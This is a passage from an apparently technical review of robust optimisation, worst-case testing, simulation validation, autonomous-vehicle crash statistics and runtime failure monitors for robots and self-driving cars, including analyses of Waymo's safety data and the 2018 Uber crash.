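Suppose two problems each occur in one week out of 100. If they are independent, they coincide in one week out of 10,000. If storms cause both, they could coincide in nearly one week out of 100. An adversary that can change how often the problems coincide will find this weakness even when the probability of each problem is correct.

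The model can also limit backlogs. One version requires the chance of a backlog on any given day to stay below a set level, such as 2%, under every distribution in the ambiguity set. This treats a backlog of one unit the same as a backlog of 1,000, so another version limits the conditional value at risk, which is the average backlog over the worst few per cent of cases. If the backlog is 100 in 3% of cases, 300 in 1% and zero otherwise, the average over the worst 5% is (3 × 100 + 1 × 300)/5 = 120.

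### From the formula to a procedure

To put this into practice, Dai and colleagues recommend six steps, illustrated here with the factory.

1. Define the invariants and the loss. Shipments never exceed the goods on hand, and the loss is the total cost of production, storage and backlog.
2. Identify the plausible kinds of change, such as a surge in demand, a closed port or a broken machine.
3. Choose the type of ambiguity set. A divergence set suits bad weeks that are already in the records and could become more common. A Wasserstein set also covers demand higher than any on record.
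4. Set its size using past periods of stress.
5. Decide how much performance to give up for protection.
6. Tie alarms during operation to breaches of the robust bound.

Their fifth step is for companies to report the expected and worst-case results together. A manager who sees "80 a day, whatever happens" might approve an order of 180 without knowing that 100 units would probably cost half as much.

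The sixth step connects the worst-case search to monitoring. If costs stay above the worst-case value for longer than chance would explain, conditions have probably moved outside the set and the guarantee no longer applies. But costs don't always change when conditions do. A shop that orders 180 units pays 80 a day whether 10% or 60% of days are busy, so its monitor would also have to count busy days.

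The steps are a sensible checklist, but Dai and colleagues describe them only briefly. The second step is the hardest, because no calculation can produce a kind of change that nobody has thought of.

### Learning to generate the worst case

Finding the worst distribution is easy when there are two levels of demand, but much harder when each scenario is an image or a week of weather across a power grid. For the harder case, Dai and colleagues rely on *Worst-case generation via minimax optimization in Wasserstein space* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2025). Yao Xie co-wrote both papers.

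The method learns a transport map T, which moves each ordinary scenario x to a more damaging one, T(x). The moved scenarios together form the worst-case distribution. The adversary chooses T to maximise the average of

C(θ, T(x)) − ‖T(x) − x‖²/(2γ).

The second term is a penalty for moving a scenario too far, and a larger γ makes the penalty smaller. Suppose the shop orders 180 and γ is 5. Moving a busy day's demand from 200 to 220 adds 80 to the cost of shortages and incurs a penalty of 20²/10 = 40, a net gain of 40 for the adversary. Moving it to 230 would add 120 but incur a penalty of 90, a net gain of 30. The map therefore sends 200 to 220. It also sends 100 to 95, which leaves the shop with more unsold stock.

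In each round, the algorithm changes every scenario slightly to make the design perform worse, then adjusts the design slightly to improve its performance. Meanwhile, a neural network learns to reproduce the changes to the scenarios. This network is the main practical gain, because it can turn new scenarios into damaging ones without repeating the search.

Cheng and colleagues compared the method's speed with that of an older approach on a small regression problem with 200 data points. The older approach finds the best move for every point before each adjustment of the design. Both reached the same solution, but the new method needed 751 gradient evaluations, about 30% fewer than the older one's 1,078.

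They then used 1,000 images of handwritten digits and 2,000 small colour photographs. They compressed each image to 32 or 256 numbers, because distances between these sets of numbers reflect the content of images better than differences between pixels. The map gradually changed images of one class towards another, including test images not used in training. For the digits, they show only the examples that changed most.

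This shows that a learned adversary can work on data with hundreds of dimensions. It is weak evidence that one would work for factories or power grids, because Cheng and colleagues tested neither. Their proofs also don't rule out that, when γ is large, the algorithm stops at a solution that neither side can improve by small changes, even though a worse distribution exists elsewhere. The researchers leave for later work how much data the method needs.

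### The power grid's two-failure rule

Power engineers have long designed for the worst case without these methods. In North America, the binding standard is *Transmission System Planning Performance Requirements*, from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). The current version took effect in July 2023. One of its requirements, known as N-1-1, is that the grid must survive the loss of one major component and then, after operators have adjusted the system, the loss of another.

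PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, sets out the test in its planning manual (PJM, 2024). Planners simulate each possible failure on its own and check that the remaining equipment stays within its emergency limits. They then adjust the simulated grid, for instance by changing which power stations run, until all equipment is back within its normal limits. They may not cut off customers to do this. Next they simulate every possible second failure, with no manual adjustments afterwards. If any equipment exceeds its emergency limit, PJM needs a plan to fix the weakness.

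Suppose a town draws 210 megawatts over three identical lines, each with a normal limit of 100 megawatts and an emergency limit of 120. After one failure, the other two carry 105 each, which is within the emergency limit. A local generator then supplies 10 megawatts, which brings them down to 100. After a second failure, the last line would have to carry 200, so the town fails the test. With a fourth line, two failures would leave 105 megawatts on each remaining line, and the town would pass without the generator.

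Dai and colleagues call this "minimax reasoning embedded in institutions". It resembles plain robust optimisation more than distributionally robust optimisation, because it treats every pair of failures alike, however unlikely. However, NERC does require planners to consider changed conditions by repeating their main studies with different assumptions about demand, power flows or generation, "within a range of credible conditions".

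The standard also limits what planners must do about extreme events, such as hurricanes, wildfires, successful cyberattacks, and two failures with no time to adjust between them. Planners have to study the ones they expect to be most severe. If a study shows failures spreading across the grid, they must evaluate ways to make the event less likely or less harmful, but they don't have to build a grid that survives it.

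### How large should the set be?

The main objection to all these methods is that the guarantee is only as good as the chosen set, and a set that is too small leaves out the event that eventually happens. On the morning of 28 April 2025, the Spanish grid was secure against any single failure by all the operators' calculations, according to the trade publication Digital Substation. At 12:32, power stations began to disconnect. More than 700 megawatts of solar power disconnected in one event near Badajoz, and almost 1,000 more in the next two seconds. The voltage rose as stations disconnected, which caused more to disconnect, and by 12:33:29 mainland Spain and Portugal had no power.

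The expert panel of ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, blamed many interacting factors, including oscillations and gaps in voltage control (ENTSO-E, 2026). N-1-1 is a stricter test than the one the grid had passed, but it would not have covered this sequence either, because it assumes that operators have time to adjust between failures.

A set of distributions that is too large can make a system useless. Suppose the factory has to keep the chance of a backlog below 2% each day, and the set includes distributions in which the factory has a 5% chance of closing for longer than its stocks last. No policy can meet the requirement, so a company that took the result literally would never switch the system on.

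Designers can use data to choose the size of the set. Kuhn and colleagues describe work by Delage and Ye, who showed how to choose a moment set that contains the true distribution with any desired confidence. Designers can also reduce the radius of a divergence or Wasserstein set as they collect more data. If 2 of 20 observed days were busy, a 95% upper limit on the true share of busy days is 28%, and the robust order is 180. If 10 of 100 were busy, the limit falls to 16%, and the shop can go back to ordering 100.

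This calculation accounts for limited data but not for change. It assumes that future customers will resemble those in the records, so more data would make the shop less cautious even if a new housing estate were about to open next door. Dai and colleagues' advice to use past periods of stress is better suited to change. If 28% of days were busy in the worst month of the past ten years, a limit of 30% has some basis, but it covers only changes about as severe as those on record.

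Another reply is to remove distributions that couldn't occur. *Partition-based Distributionally Robust Optimization via Optimal Transport with Order Cone Constraints* (2019) argues that protecting against unrealistic distributions makes decisions more cautious than necessary, and adds information about the distribution's shape to a Wasserstein set. *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) develops ways to combine sets of different kinds. In the shop example, knowing that demand never exceeds 200 also ruled out some distributions. But each added restriction is another assumption that can fail. If a delivery app started sending the shop new customers, a limit of 200 would exclude the days that cause the largest losses.

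The system's own actions can also change the distribution. In a supply chain, a small rise in customers' orders can lead each supplier to order a little extra from the next, until the factory receives a surge of orders much larger than the original rise. A set based on records from before the automated system was installed may not contain the demand that the system creates.

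## How can one tell whether the search found enough and still applies in deployment?

A failure found in a realistic simulation proves that the system has a fault, but a search that finds nothing proves much less. The system may be sound, the search may be weak, or the simulator may lack the condition that causes the failure. When Lee and colleagues' search found no near collision in an encounter, the result alone could not show which of these explanations was right. Developers therefore have to test the search as well as the system.

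### What the search has covered

Most developers start by dividing the operational design domain into categories, such as weather, light, road layout and the behaviour of other road users, and counting how many their tests have reached. Ten factors with four values each give 4¹⁰ combinations, or about a million, and each would need many runs at different speeds and distances. Testers often settle for covering every pair of values, such as rain with a left turn. There are 720 pairs, a single test covers 45 of them, and about 30 well-chosen tests can cover them all. But 30 tests can include at most 30 of the 64 combinations of values for any three factors. Low sun, a dirty camera and a running child may never have occurred in the same test, even though the tests cover every pair.

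The result also depends on how finely the engineers divide the categories. If "stopped school bus" is a single category, they could tick it off after one test on a sunny day. A checklist would have caught Waymo's school-bus fault only if it had included a taxi that stops for the bus and then tries to get out of its way. Such lists come from hazard analysis, which Bloomfield and Rushby describe as "not an exact science".

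Weighting each category by how often the vehicles will meet it gives a better measure of coverage. Tests that cover 95% of the categories but leave out heavy rain cover at most 88% of winter driving if 12% of winter miles are in heavy rain. A high share of miles can also mislead, because most of the deaths could occur in the missing 0.1%.

### Estimating what the search missed

The 3/n rule gives an upper bound on the failure rate after n runs without a failure, and this bound is worth calculating for each category. If the taxi completes 30,000 runs on ordinary streets and 300 past school buses without a failure, the bound is one failure in 10,000 runs for ordinary streets and one in 100 for school buses. The rule requires runs drawn at random from the conditions on the road. A worst-case search chooses its runs, so 30,000 unsuccessful attempts to make the taxi crash can't be converted into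 a crash rate.

Engineers can also test the search by planting faults. Suppose they put 20 faults into copies of the taxi's software, such as a delayed braking command or a wrong sign in a steering formula, and the search finds 16 of them. It has also found 24 real faults. If it catches 80% of real faults as well, there are about 24/0.8 = 30 in total, and six remain. But 20 planted faults is a small sample. The 95% interval for the catch rate runs from 56% to 94%, so the number of remaining faults could be from about one to 19. The estimate also assumes that planted faults are as hard to find as real ones, and engineers can only plant faults they have thought of.

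*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) tests a language model that reads crash reports and judges whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Jang planted changes in 50 reports, knowing how each should affect the model's rating. When a change added an injury, an airbag deployment or the arrival of the police, the model raised its rating in 94% to 100% of cases. When a change should have had no effect, the rating stayed the same in only 82% of cases. A detector can thus catch nearly every planted problem and still raise many false alarms, so testers should plant harmless changes as well as faults.

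Two independent searches can also give an estimate, by a method that biologists use to count fish. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back and see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Suppose team A finds 40 faults, team B finds 30, and 12 are the same. Team B has found 12/40, or 30%, of team A's faults. If it finds 30% of all faults, its 30 faults imply a total of 100. In general,

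N ≈ a·b/m,

where a and b are the numbers the two teams found and m is the number they have in common. Together the teams have found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different faults, so about 42 remain.

This capture-recapture estimate can be far too low when some faults are easier to find than others. Suppose there are 100 faults, of which 20 are easy to find and 80 are hard, and each team finds 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. On average, each team finds 18 + 8 = 26 faults, and about 17 of these are found by both teams. The formula gives 26 × 26/17 ≈ 40. The teams have found 35 faults between them, so they would think five were left when there are 65.

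If the teams divide the work so that one studies weather and the other traffic, the overlap will be small and the estimate too high. If both use a simulator without fog, neither will find the faults that fog causes, and the estimate won't include them. A high estimate is therefore a good reason to keep searching, but a low one is only weak evidence that the search can stop.

### The gap between simulation and the road

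In 2010 the control engineers John Doyle and David Alderson described a problem that the safety researcher David Woods later called Doyle's catch. Modern simulation and prototyping tools let a team demonstrate almost anything under sufficiently ideal conditions. Real conditions are rarely that ideal, and the demonstrated system may not be robust enough to cope with them.

In Jäger and colleagues' tests of their delivery robot, even the more realistic simulator, which included wheel slip and sensor noise, understated how far the real robot would stray from its path by a factor of more than three.

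Engineers validate a simulator by comparing it with real-world recordings. They can give the simulated car the same steering and braking commands as a real one and measure how far the two paths diverge. Aircraft engineers do this with flight-test records. To validate simulated camera images, engineers can check whether the software misses the same objects in them as in real footage of the same scene. To validate simulated traffic, they can compare how often simulated and real drivers cut in, brake hard or follow too closely.

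A simulator needs to match how often rare events occur, as well as the averages. Two simulators might both have an average gap of 30 metres between cars, but one produces a gap of less than 5 metres once in 1,000 times and the other once in 100,000. If most crashes begin with a short gap, their estimated crash rates could differ by a factor of a hundred. The most direct check is to compare the predicted failure rate with the rate on the road, but for rare failures this takes the most miles of driving.

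A simulated crash rate is hard to interpret without that comparison. For example, *TeraSim* (2025) ran Autoware Universe, an open-source driving program, through about 6,000 episodes of simulated traffic and estimated one crash every 240 miles. The program received perfect information about traffic lights and surrounding objects, so the estimate leaves out crashes caused by poor perception. The simulated traffic might also be more dangerous than real traffic, which would make the estimate too high. The simulation alone cannot show which error is larger.

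*TeraSim* also puts this rate at about 2,000 times that of an average human driver, but the human figure it uses, 1.86 crashes per million miles, appears to count each crash once. Waymo warns against this in the notes to its public safety data. An average American crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so there are 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. A test of one car measures how often that car crashes, so the matching human figure is the number of crashed vehicles. Using it lowers the ratio to about 1,260, which is still very bad for Autoware. But the same mistake would make a taxi fleet that crashes as often as human drivers look almost twice as dangerous as it is.

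Simulated and real results can also be compared by type of crash. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the one who had to respond. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found a similar pattern on real streets. Waymo's taxis ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, but other vehicles ran into the taxis only 40% less often. The agreement is encouraging but loose, because the simulations covered fatal crashes and the street data covered mostly minor ones.

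### Checks after release

Once the system is in use, its operator can compare the conditions in the logs with those in the tests. If the robust design allowed for rain on 5% to 15% of miles, and it rains on 22% of them in November, the guarantee no longer applies, even if no taxi has crashed. A small excess may be due to chance. The shop owner in the earlier example prepared for up to 30% busy days. If 33 of the last 100 days were busy, the true share could easily be 30%, but with that share, 45 or more busy days would happen only about once in a thousand times.

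A combination of conditions can also be new even when each condition is within its tested range. In December 2025, for example, a power cut in San Francisco darkened traffic signals for many taxis at once.

Operators should also count the events that fit no test category. Suppose that in a million miles a fleet logs 400 cases of hard braking or swerving. Reviewers sort them into types and find that 12 types occurred only once. A formula from the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing estimates the chance that the next event will be of a type never seen before as

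(number of types seen once)/(number of events) = 12/400 = 3%.

The types seen only once were nearly missed, so they indicate how many others were missed altogether. At 400 events per million miles, the fleet will at first meet about 12 new types per million miles. If that rate jumps when the service opens in another city, the old tests probably don't cover that city well. But like other monitors, the log misses anything the taxi fails to detect.

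Near misses and minor crashes provide evidence sooner than serious crashes because they are more common. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) reports that 6.1 million miles with trained operators were enough to detect moderate to large differences in the rate of minor collisions. But minor crashes are an unreliable guide to serious ones. Waymo's figures for human drivers imply about 18 injury crashes for every crash with a serious injury or death. The company's taxis had about 183 injury crashes by June 2026, so the human ratio would predict about ten serious ones, but there were about three. For another system, the same ratio could predict too few serious crashes.

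Engineers can learn more from each incident by replaying it in simulation. The 2020 figures included collisions from simulations of what would have happened if Waymo's test driver had not taken over. After a real failure, engineers should first check that the old software also fails in the replay. If it doesn't, the simulator is missing something that mattered. They can then run the repaired software and vary the speeds, distances and timing to see whether the repair works in similar situations.

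An update also needs a fresh search, because replays test only for failures that are already known.

### What the crash record shows

By June 2026 Waymo's taxis had driven nearly 275 million miles, the distance in Kalra and Paddock's 2016 calculation about deaths. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) puts their total at 170.7 million miles at the end of 2025, so they drove more than a third of the June total in the first half of 2026.

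The same paper summarises a study in which Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re examined insurance claims. The study also compared the taxis with cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which have better safety equipment and fewer claims than average.

| Source | Driverless miles | Comparison group | Result, with 95% interval where available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues, 2021–2024 | 50 million | All drivers in the same urban areas, without freeways | 68% fewer crashes that people would report to the police (60% to 75%); 81% fewer injury crashes (68% to 89%) |
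| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | Local drivers on surface streets, weighted towards the areas where the taxis drive | 82% fewer injury crashes (about 79% to 85%); 95% fewer with serious injury or death (about 85% to 99%) |
| Swiss Re and Waymo | 25.3 million | All drivers | 92% fewer injury claims |
| Swiss Re and Waymo | 25.3 million | Drivers of newer cars | 90% fewer injury claims |

The intervals for Waymo depend on the number of crashes. Its cars had about 183 crashes with injuries, where human drivers would have had 1,024, and three with serious injuries or deaths, where human drivers would have had 58. Waymo uses the methods of a peer-reviewed study by Kusano and colleagues (2025), which covered 56.7 million miles and found that the largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections.

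The studies agree that the taxis crash less, but how much less depends on how they are compared with human drivers. Companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage, while human drivers don't report about half of all crashes. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the reports on 736 crashes and kept the 22% they thought a reasonable person would have reported. Waymo instead raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to the police. Without this adjustment, its 82% reduction would be about 74%.

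The choice of human crash rate greatly affects the result in San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues put the human injury-crash rate for the urban area at 1.27 per million miles, while Waymo uses 6.71 because it gives more weight to the busy streets where its taxis drive and adds unreported crashes. Teoh and colleagues therefore estimate a 76% reduction in injury crashes, and Waymo estimates 90%. In Austin, Teoh and colleagues found a crash rate 3% higher than human drivers', based on only two crashes. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles there and reports 84% fewer injury crashes.

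Many driverless taxis are also empty when they crash, so there are fewer people to injure. Jang found that someone was hurt in 28% of the more serious driverless crashes, compared with 66% of similar crashes involving human drivers. Counting only occupied taxis raises the driverless figure to 44%, so empty taxis account for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that its airbag figures, which show a similar reduction of 82%, don't depend on whether anyone is in the taxi.

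According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, and the federal data are not good enough for continuous monitoring of a large expansion. Other companies' crash rates are therefore unknown. Jang avoided the need for mileage by comparing the mix of crash types across all operators. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit another vehicle 0.12 times as often as another vehicle hit them (95% interval 0.05 to 0.23), whereas the ratio for human drivers is one. This ratio does not measure how often the cars crash.

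### Why a good average does not settle the matter

A low crash rate is strong evidence that Waymo's taxis handle ordinary driving well, but it doesn't show that the search found the rare failures, because rare failures hardly affect the average. Waymo's injury-crash rate is 0.67 per million miles, with a 95% interval of about 0.58 to 0.78. If an undiscovered fault caused one injury crash every 100 million miles, removing it would lower the rate to 0.66, a change far too small to notice. At the fleet's pace in early 2026, that fault would still cause about two injury crashes a year.

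Part of the advantage may also come from faults that only human drivers have. Teoh and colleagues point out that the human figures include impaired, distracted and aggressive drivers. A driverless taxi can avoid these faults and crash far less often than the average driver, yet still have a dangerous flaw of its own.

Deaths are too rare for a firm comparison even now. At the human rate in the four areas that Teoh and colleagues studied, vehicles covering 271 million miles would be involved in about six fatal crashes. If the taxis were twice as safe, they would be involved in about three, but a fleet no safer than human drivers would have three or fewer about 15% of the time. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths.

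The record also doesn't show how the taxis would perform in conditions they have rarely or never driven in. Waymo's comparison excludes freeways, and its five areas have little snow. Even within those areas, an injury rate doesn't count dangerous mistakes that happened to hurt nobody, such as passing a stopped school bus.

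## What can a runtime monitor detect, and what does it miss?

Crash figures reveal a weakness only after it has hurt people, and a monitor compiled from logical rules reacts only when the system breaks a rule. Other runtime monitors are designed to detect problems earlier, and they differ mainly in what they measure.

| What the monitor watches | Example on a taxi | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
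| The remaining margin to a limit | Spare stopping distance behind the car ahead | An object the taxi hasn't detected |
| The inputs | Camera images unlike those in training | A familiar-looking scene that the taxi misreads |
| The system's own uncertainty | Planned routes that scatter widely | A confident mistake |
| Disagreement between components | Radar detects an obstacle and the camera doesn't | An error that both share |
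| Slow drift in performance | More safety-filter corrections each week | A single sudden failure |

The margin is the most direct of these signals because it measures how close the taxi is to breaking a rule. Unfamiliar inputs are weaker evidence, since a taxi can cope with many things it has never met, such as a bus in a new colour. Uncertainty and disagreement help only if the error produces them. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a car that predicts what its sensors will report and treats a large mismatch as a warning. If the car can't see white trucks against clouds, the truck is missing from both the prediction and the sensor reports, so the car gets no warning before it hits one.

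To detect slow drift in a supply chain, Dai and colleagues suggest comparing the variance of orders reaching the factory with the variance of customer demand. If the standard deviation is 30 units for orders and 10 for demand, the ratio of the variances is 900/100 = 9, so the chain is greatly amplifying small changes. They advise setting alarm thresholds by explicitly weighing missed detections, false alarms, delay and the workload of the people who review alarms against one another.

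### Adding up small changes

The cumulative-sum test, which the British statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, makes part of that trade-off easy to calculate. Suppose a fleet's safety filter corrects the planner 16 times a day on average, with a standard deviation of 4, and the engineers want to know if the average rises to 20. Each day they update a running sum S:

S(today) = max(0, S(yesterday) + corrections today − 18).

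The 18 is halfway between the two averages. S tends to fall by 2 a day before the rise and grow by 2 a day after it, and the formula stops it from going below zero. If the daily counts follow a bell curve, a count of x adds (x − 18)/4 to the logarithm of the odds that the rise has happened, so S is a running total of evidence.

In this series, the average rises on day 5:

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
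|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrections | 15 | 19 | 14 | 17 | 21 | 19 | 23 | 18 | 22 | 24 | 20 |
| Minus 18 | −3 | 1 | −4 | −1 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| S | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 9 | 9 | 13 | 19 | 21 |

The test raises the alarm on day 7 with a threshold of 8, on day 10 with a threshold of 16, and on day 11 with a threshold of 20. No single day looks alarming, since even 24 corrections is only two standard deviations above the old average.

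A higher threshold delays the alarm a little but makes false alarms much rarer. The averages in the table are approximate and assume that daily counts are independent and follow a bell curve. The last row is for a simpler rule, which raises an alarm on any day with more than 28 corrections, three standard deviations above normal.

| Alarm rule | Days between false alarms | Days to detect a rise to 20 |
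|---|---|---|
| S above 8 | 39 | 4 |
| S above 16 | 340 | 8 |
| S above 20 | 940 | 10 |
| One day above 28 | 740 | 44 |

Adding up the evidence detects the change about four times as fast as the single-day rule, with fewer false alarms. It is much slower to detect changes smaller than the one the engineers designed it for. If the average rises only to 17, a test with a threshold of 16 takes about 77 days to detect the change. The test may never detect gradual drift if the engineers recalculate the normal average every month, because each small rise becomes part of the new normal. They also need to count corrections per mile, or the alarm will go off whenever the fleet grows.

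### A threshold with an error bound

The cumulative-sum test needs a model of normal variation, while conformal prediction sets the threshold without such a model, using a set of past runs called calibration runs.

Suppose a robot has completed nine successful runs, and a monitor has given each moment of each run a score for how unusual it looked. The engineers take the highest score in each run and sort them:

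2.1, 2.4, 2.6, 2.9, 3.0, 3.3, 3.7, 4.2, 5.0.

They want a false alarm in at most 20% of successful runs. Writing n for the number of calibration runs and δ for the permitted rate, the threshold is the score at position

k = (1 − δ)(n + 1), rounded up.

Here k is 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the threshold is 4.2. If the next successful run comes from the same conditions as the other nine, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. It exceeds 4.2 only if it comes ninth or tenth, which has a probability of 2/10. The scores don't have to follow any particular distribution.

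*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) proves that the chance of any false alarm during a successful run is at most δ. The proof requires the calibration runs and the new run to be independent draws from the same distribution.

Suppose new lighting in the warehouse raises every score by 1. Four of the nine calibration runs would now exceed 4.2, so the false-alarm rate would be around 44% instead of 20%. Lowering every score by 1 would be worse, because a failing run that would have scored 5.0 would score 4.0 and the monitor would miss it. False alarms would become rarer, so checking the false-alarm bound would not reveal the missed failures.

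A bound on false alarms also doesn't limit missed failures, even in unchanged conditions. To limit those, engineers need examples of failure. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a monitor that warns when the robot comes close enough to a state that a person has marked as an error. The same ranking rule then limits how often the monitor fails to warn when the person would have. A stricter limit widens the zone around each known error, which can cause more false alarms.

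### What tests on robots have found

In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) tested a monitor called FIPER on three simulated tasks and two tasks with real robots, folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair.

FIPER combines a measure of how unfamiliar an observation is with a measure of how uncertain the robot's controller is. To measure unfamiliarity, it uses a network with fixed random weights to turn each observation into a list of numbers, and trains another network to reproduce those numbers on successful runs. The two networks' outputs are similar for familiar scenes and differ for unfamiliar ones. To measure uncertainty, it draws many candidate movements from the controller and calculates how scattered they are. It uses entropy rather than variance so that a clean split between grasping from the left and from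 the right does not count as uncertainty.

| Alarm rule | Failures detected | Successful runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Both signals high, threshold without a proved bound | 91% | 35% |
| Both signals high, time-varying threshold with a bound | 72% | 16% |
| Both signals high, constant threshold with a bound | 59% | 13% |
| Either signal high, threshold without a proved bound | 100% | 95% |

The bounded thresholds were set for false-alarm rates between 1% and 10%, but the measured rates were 13% and 16%. Shift is probably the cause, because the researchers deliberately changed the conditions in many test runs, for example by using blocks of a different size. The small number of calibration runs may also have contributed, since the real-robot tasks had ten each, and ten runs can't support a bound below 1 in 11.

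A year later, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *EgoOddball*, compared FIPER with a clock that had no sensors and raised an alarm when a run had lasted longer than most successful ones. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successful runs that triggered no alarm. On the task of pushing a T-shaped block into place, the clock scored 97% and FIPER 71%. The clock matched or beat FIPER on four of the five tasks.

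The clock scores well because a successful run stops when the robot finishes, while a failed run usually continues until time runs out. In one real chair-pushing example, the successful run ended at step 16 and the failed one at step 48, so an alarm at step 24 separated them without predicting anything. Li and colleagues confirmed the cause in 816 new runs. Changing only the rule for when a run stops raised the clock's score from 50%, no better than guessing, to 96.5%.

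FIPER does better when the scoring gives more credit for early alarms. On that measure, the clock never significantly beat it and was clearly worse on two tasks. Li and colleagues also analyzed separately the runs that were still going a quarter of the way through the time limit. On those runs, FIPER's balanced accuracy was 55% for sorting blocks and 60% for stacking them, a little better than guessing. On the T-shaped block task, it was no better than guessing at any of the three points they checked.

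In a separate test of 1,248 runs, the researchers measured how much camera images add to a monitor that already uses the robot's position and movements. The images raised the chance of ranking a failed run above a successful one by 0.35 percentage points, far below the 2 points they had set in advance as worthwhile. Overall, the evidence that these monitors give useful early warning is still weak. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) points out that fast detection alone proves little, since a monitor that flags every run immediately has a perfect detection time.

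### Why most alarms can be false

Even a very accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms if real hazards are rare. Suppose a taxi meets one real hazard of a certain kind in 10,000 hours. Its monitor detects 99% of them and raises one false alarm every 100 hours. In 10,000 hours there will be 100 false alarms and 0.99 real ones on average, so the share of alarms that are real is

0.99/(0.99 + 100) ≈ 1%.

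Detecting every hazard would hardly change this. For half the alarms to be real, false alarms would have to become about 100 times rarer.

The share of a robot monitor's alarms that are correct depends on how often the robot fails. If half of all runs fail, a monitor that detects 91% of failures and flags 35% of successful runs will be correct in 72% of its alarms. If one run in 100 fails, fewer than 3% of its alarms will be correct. Test sets usually contain many failures because researchers need them, so the share of correct alarms in a test can greatly overstate the share in actual use.

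False alarms can also be dangerous when they trigger the brakes. Tesla owners complained of "phantom braking", in which the car slowed for no apparent reason, typically by 10 to 20 mph at highway speed. According to NHTSA, complaints grew from 99 at the end of 2021 to 314 by mid-February 2022, when it opened an investigation. NHTSA's closing record (2026) lists 1,182 reports. The agency closed the case because the demonstrated hazard to drivers was low, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

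Engineers can reduce false alarms by waiting for more evidence, as the cumulative-sum test does. The delay matters little when the problem is a drift over weeks, but even one second can be too long when a pedestrian is in the road.

### The 2018 Uber crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier. The NTSB's accident report lists how the software classified her.

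| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
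| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of the woman's earlier positions. Without that record it couldn't detect that she was moving steadily across the road, so it treated her as stationary or predicted that she would travel along a lane, as vehicles and bicycles usually do. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because the designers had not provided for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

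Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 50 metres from the pedestrian 2.6 seconds before impact, and it could have stopped in about 42 metres within Uber's braking limits. At 1.2 seconds before impact, it was about 22 metres away and needed at least 27 metres to stop.

The software then did nothing for one more second. Uber had programmed this delay, which it called action suppression, because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The delay gave the software time to confirm the hazard and the human operator time to take over, but the software didn't alert her when the delay began. She had been looking down for most of the last six seconds, and the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact.

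Bloomfield and Rushby use the crash to explain why perception is so hard to guard. Their term "guard" covers safety filters and monitors that can trigger a response. Many guards check a proposed action against the system's model of the world, which is the software's current list of objects and their expected movements. Until 1.5 seconds before impact, a guard that relied on Uber's model would have found nothing about to enter the car's path, so it would have let the car drive on even if its logic had been proved correct.

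A monitor that checked for disagreement between successive classifications of an object might have done better. If the software keeps reclassifying an object in the road, from vehicle to unknown object to bicycle, that is good evidence that it hasn't identified the object reliably. Slowing down would have been a reasonable response. But the software probably also reclassifies harmless objects repeatedly, so this monitor would raise false alarms too.

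Volvo had also fitted the car with an emergency braking system that used its own radar and camera, but this system switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed the sensors worked ideally, so these results are probably optimistic.

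A more recent case also raises the question of what a monitor can check its sensors against. According to FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*, Tesla introduced a monitor for poor visibility when it gave up radar and relied on cameras alone. The monitor therefore has no radar readings to compare with the camera images. US regulators know of nine incidents that might be linked to the monitor, including a fatal crash, and are reviewing six more. In March 2026 they opened an engineering analysis of whether it detects poor visibility and warns the driver in time (NHTSA, 2026). A letter to Tesla (NHTSA, 2026) shows that the regulators were still gathering information in July, so they have not yet established that the monitor is at fault.

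### Guards that need no machine learning

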